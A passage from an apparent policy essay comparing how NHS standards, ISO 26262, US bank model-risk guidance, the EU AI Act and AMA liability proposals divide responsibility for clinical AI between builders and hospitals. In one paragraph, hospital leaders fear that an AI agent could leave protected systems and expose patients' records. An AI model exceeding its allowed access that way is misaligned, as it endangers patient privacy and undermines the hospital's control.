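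The legal duty is also weaker than Oskrochi and colleagues suggest when they call compliance a legal requirement. NHS England says that organisations must for now "have regard to" the standards. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 would allow a revised version to use the words "must comply" and apply that duty to software suppliers too. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 wanted the standards to stay mandatory. It then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026.

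In its consultation, NHS England asks whether to keep the safety officer, whether someone who is not a registered health or care professional could do the job, and whether the guidance should cover AI. It also asks about accountability for risks that transfer from one system to another. Opening the role to safety engineers would enlarge the pool of candidates and bring in people who can question a manufacturer's technical claims. It could also leave a hospital with no clinician asking what happens on the night shift, unless the standards required both a clinician and an engineer.

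The NHS's new assessment form for suppliers, in use since April 2026, no longer requires the named safety officer to have taken the NHS's own training, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed* (2026). HSSIB reports that NHS England is planning a formal curriculum for safety officers, which may eventually replace that training.

### Agreements between carmakers and suppliers

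Under the NHS standards, a hospital usually receives the manufacturer's analysis with a finished product, but carmakers and their suppliers are supposed to divide the work before it starts. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, calls for a *development interface agreement* when two companies share the development of a safety-related part. The agreement names a safety manager on each side, specifies who will carry out each activity, and lists the information and documents each company must give the other.

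Some suppliers develop a part before they know which car it will go into. They must write down their assumptions about the car, and the carmaker must check that these hold before using the part. A company that sells the same sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals is in a similar position. A hospital could ask the company for a list of its assumptions, such as "vital signs arrive within 15 minutes", and check them before buying.

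The comparison has limits. Both parties to a car agreement are usually engineers who can read each other's documents. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, but a learned model can do harm while working as its builders designed it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of hazard. Companies also seldom publish their agreements, so outsiders cannot count how many firms keep to them, as Oskrochi and colleagues did for hospitals.

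### The validator in a bank

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, that separated three roles. Developers build and document a model. The business unit that uses it is generally responsible for the risk it creates. Validators, who should be independent of both, test whether the model is sound and suits its purpose. The guidance applied the same principles to models that banks buy.

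The guidance's central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and bring about changes. Under the guidance, this required incentives, competence and influence. By that measure, OpenAI's expert testers had the competence to sense a problem with the GPT-4o update but too little influence to delay it.

A validator helps with the free-riding problem because checking is their whole job. But validators can share the developers' blind spots. A statistician who validates a sepsis model from the hospital's records cannot tell how long after taking a reading nurses type it in if the records show only the time of entry. A hospital that copied the banks would need validators who talk to ward staff, and a small hospital might not be able to afford any.

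### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides legal responsibility for "high-risk" systems between those who build them and those who use them. The category includes many systems used in hiring and in access to essential services. A provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, test it, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor its performance after sale. A deployer, which uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it appears to present a risk. The people the deployer assigns to oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

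A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This rule might have helped in a case like the cost algorithm, but only if the manufacturer had sold it purely as a spending forecast and the hospitals had chosen to use the forecast as a measure of need. If the manufacturer had marketed it for choosing patients, the manufacturer would have kept the duty to justify that use, but in either case someone would have had to write down what the system was for.

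These duties don't apply yet, so nobody can measure compliance with them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

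| Document | Builder's part | User's part | What passes between them | Who else checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS standards | Hazard log and safety case for the product | Hazard log and safety case for its own setting | Safety case report; incident reports | No national body routinely |
| ISO 26262 | Safety work that the agreement gives the supplier | The carmaker's share, and fitting the parts together | Documents that the agreement lists | Independent assessors, for the riskier parts |
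| US bank guidance of 2011 | Development, testing and documentation | Responsibility for the risk in use | Documentation; results from use | Independent validators; bank examiners |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, testing, instructions, monitoring | Use as instructed, human oversight, monitoring | Instructions for use; reports of risks and incidents | National regulators |

All four sets of rules make the builder responsible for explaining the system and the user responsible for the setting in which it is used. The NHS standards are the most explicit about having a clinician on both the builder's and the user's side, and the bank guidance is the most explicit about independence. None can guarantee that anyone will think of a particular assumption, but the car agreements and the NHS logs give people a place to write it down.

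### Who should pay for the harm

Deciding who pays when a patient is hurt can also influence behaviour. In late October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers, and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) summarises the AMA's principle: accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), physicians should not have to stand between AI and patients when they don't control so much of its development and use.

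The reasoning resembles the *least-cost avoider* principle, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the law puts the cost of an accident on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, that party has a reason to prevent it, and society spends the least on accidents and precautions combined.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same sepsis model and could face two problems, a software bug and nurses entering readings late. Each problem would do $50,000 of harm a year at every hospital, or $10 million a year across all 200.

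| Fault | Cost if the developer prevents it | Cost if the 200 hospitals prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | $300,000 for one repair | $4 million, at $20,000 each for testing |
| Late readings | $2 million, at $10,000 for each site visit | $100,000, at $500 each for asking the nurses |

Preventing either fault is worth the cost, whichever party does it. The developer can deal with the bug for less than a tenth of what it would cost the hospitals, and the hospitals can deal with the late readings for a twentieth of what it would cost the developer. The principle therefore divides responsibility fault by fault, much as a hazard log does, instead of making one party answerable for the whole system.

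Responsibility is harder to assign for faults that the developer and clinicians can only find together, such as missed sepsis in patients on steroids. Making the developer liable for these faults would give it a reason to pay clinicians to help find them, but only if somebody already suspected a problem.

A court also has to decide afterwards who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and in hindsight every precaution looks cheap. In *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, points to the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model and the problem of damage that surfaces only after a system is in use. Records of who checked what would make the court's job easier, which is another reason to keep a hazard log.

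The AMA has an interest in the outcome. Before the framework appeared, it had urged the federal government to support limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. In November 2026 it called for state and federal laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when the product injures a patient. That protection goes further than the principle, because a physician could use a tool as intended and still overlook an obvious sign of illness at the bedside, where the physician is the person who can most easily catch the mistake.

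Another of the AMA's proposals fits the principle better. When a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for any resulting harmful errors. The requirement takes away the physician's simplest precaution, which is not to use the product. The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance, since a physician can't guard against a weakness the company hasn't disclosed.

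### What developers and hospitals want

Contracts can override rules about who pays. Bettelheim and Owens describe a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor can also ask for an indemnification clause, under which the customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses if somebody sues. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework opposes such clauses.

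Developers have a reasonable argument for terms like these. A developer can't see the patient, may not know which settings the hospital chose, and can't control how quickly a nurse responds. If it had to pay for every bad outcome, it might raise its prices or stop selling to hospitals with the sickest patients. The argument is much weaker for faults in the model itself, which the hospital usually can't inspect.

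Hospitals worry that they already bear the risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told a *Newsweek* conference in October that health care providers are liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He said health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models are in a "standoff" over "who's going to be responsible and control the agents". Clinicians may not know why an agent took an action, such as ordering a test. Hospitals also fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records.

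Anderson's phrase and the least-cost avoider principle both tie responsibility to control. The hospital has few ways to prevent a mistake if the laboratory decides what an agent may do and can update it overnight, but it has more if it sets the agent's permissions and can switch the agent off. Tanner's article gives Anderson's account but no laboratory's, so it doesn't establish what the laboratories have offered.

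Some companies may accept part of the risk. Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability, and that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, had obtained malpractice insurance. One company's policy is weak evidence of a trend, but an insurer that has to pay for errors has its own reason to ask how a company tests its product.

### The clinician as the last check

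Many rules rely on a clinician to review what the AI recommends. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), a critique in *The BMJ*, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. It argues that relying on clinicians this way shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and cannot reliably catch the errors of a system whose workings they can't see.

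Its example is an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the lump as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document and justify the decision, and may face a lawsuit if the tool was right.

An unnecessary biopsy seldom leads to a lawsuit, but missing a cancer that the computer had flagged could be very hard to defend. A doctor who would normally treat a missed cancer as 19 times worse than a needless biopsy might therefore act as if it were 50 times worse. The doctor would then order a biopsy when the risk of cancer was about 2% instead of 5%, and patients would have more biopsies than their interests justify. Making clinicians liable for every disagreement may thus weaken the independent judgement that the rule relies on.

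The circuit-board experiment and the Kenyan clinicians' response to harmful advice both support much of the critique. More careful review would not have helped with the cost algorithm, because the bias was not visible in any single patient's score.

There is still a good case for leaving the final decision about a patient to a clinician. A clinician can examine the patient, ask about something the software did not account for, and explain the choice to the family. Even an imperfect reviewer can be worth having, as the students were in the circuit-board experiment. If the law excused clinicians whenever they followed the software, they would have less reason to check for themselves.

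The AMA wants clinicians to keep this authority. "Clinical decision-making must still lie with clinicians," its chief medical information officer, Margaret Lozovatsky, said in Justice (2025), *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*. That is compatible with limiting their liability, as long as the law separates responsibility for the decision from responsibility for the tool. A clinician can reasonably answer for whether a decision was sensible given the patient and the tool's output, while the developer and the hospital answer for whether the tool was fit to produce that output. The difficult cases are those in which a clinician had reason to doubt the tool but no time to investigate. In those cases, the hospital's staffing may matter more than anyone's judgement.

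### What US hospitals report

The United States has no pair of standards like England's, but federal rules have given some duties to both physicians and developers. According to an AMA summary, one rule, as finalised, required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination by algorithms. Another required developers of electronic records to give users certain information about the AI in them.

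*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 results of the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey, which the federal health IT office supports. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested for bias. As shares of all hospitals, about 40% reported local accuracy testing and 29% reported bias testing.

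Hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to report local testing. This matches the staffing problem in England. The hospitals least able to test a model may also rely most on a vendor's figures.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, the federal office's brief on the 2024 survey, reports that hospitals commonly held more than one party accountable for evaluating predictive AI, such as a committee, department heads or IT staff. These parties may divide the work sensibly, with a department judging the clinical value and IT staff checking the data, or each may expect another to do it, a problem known as the volunteer's dilemma. The survey answers would look the same in both cases.

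Answers about testing are just as hard to interpret. A hospital can truthfully say that it tested a model for accuracy whether it followed 20,000 patients for a year or looked at 50 charts before launch. The answer doesn't show what the test found, whether a clinician and an engineer both saw the result, or whether anybody would have switched the model off after a bad one. The person who fills in the form may not know the answer, and may prefer one that makes the hospital look good.

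The English study also relied on self-reporting, but it asked organisations to count documents, and most systems had none. Asking English hospitals whether they assessed the safety of their software would probably have produced more favourable results. The two countries' figures aren't comparable, because the English ones cover every kind of health software and concern two specific reports. Still, the contrast suggests a better way to survey US hospitals. Researchers could pick one model at random from each hospital's list and ask for the latest test report, the date, the names of the people who approved it, and one thing that changed as a result.

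Even that would show only that the paperwork exists. To find out whether governance protects patients, researchers would have to link those records to errors and outcomes, and account for well-run hospitals tending to have both better paperwork and better care. They would also need to include the tools hospitals adopt fastest. "The tools that are most adopted have been least evaluated," said Derek Angus, lead author of a 2025 summit report on AI in health care, according to Medical Brief.
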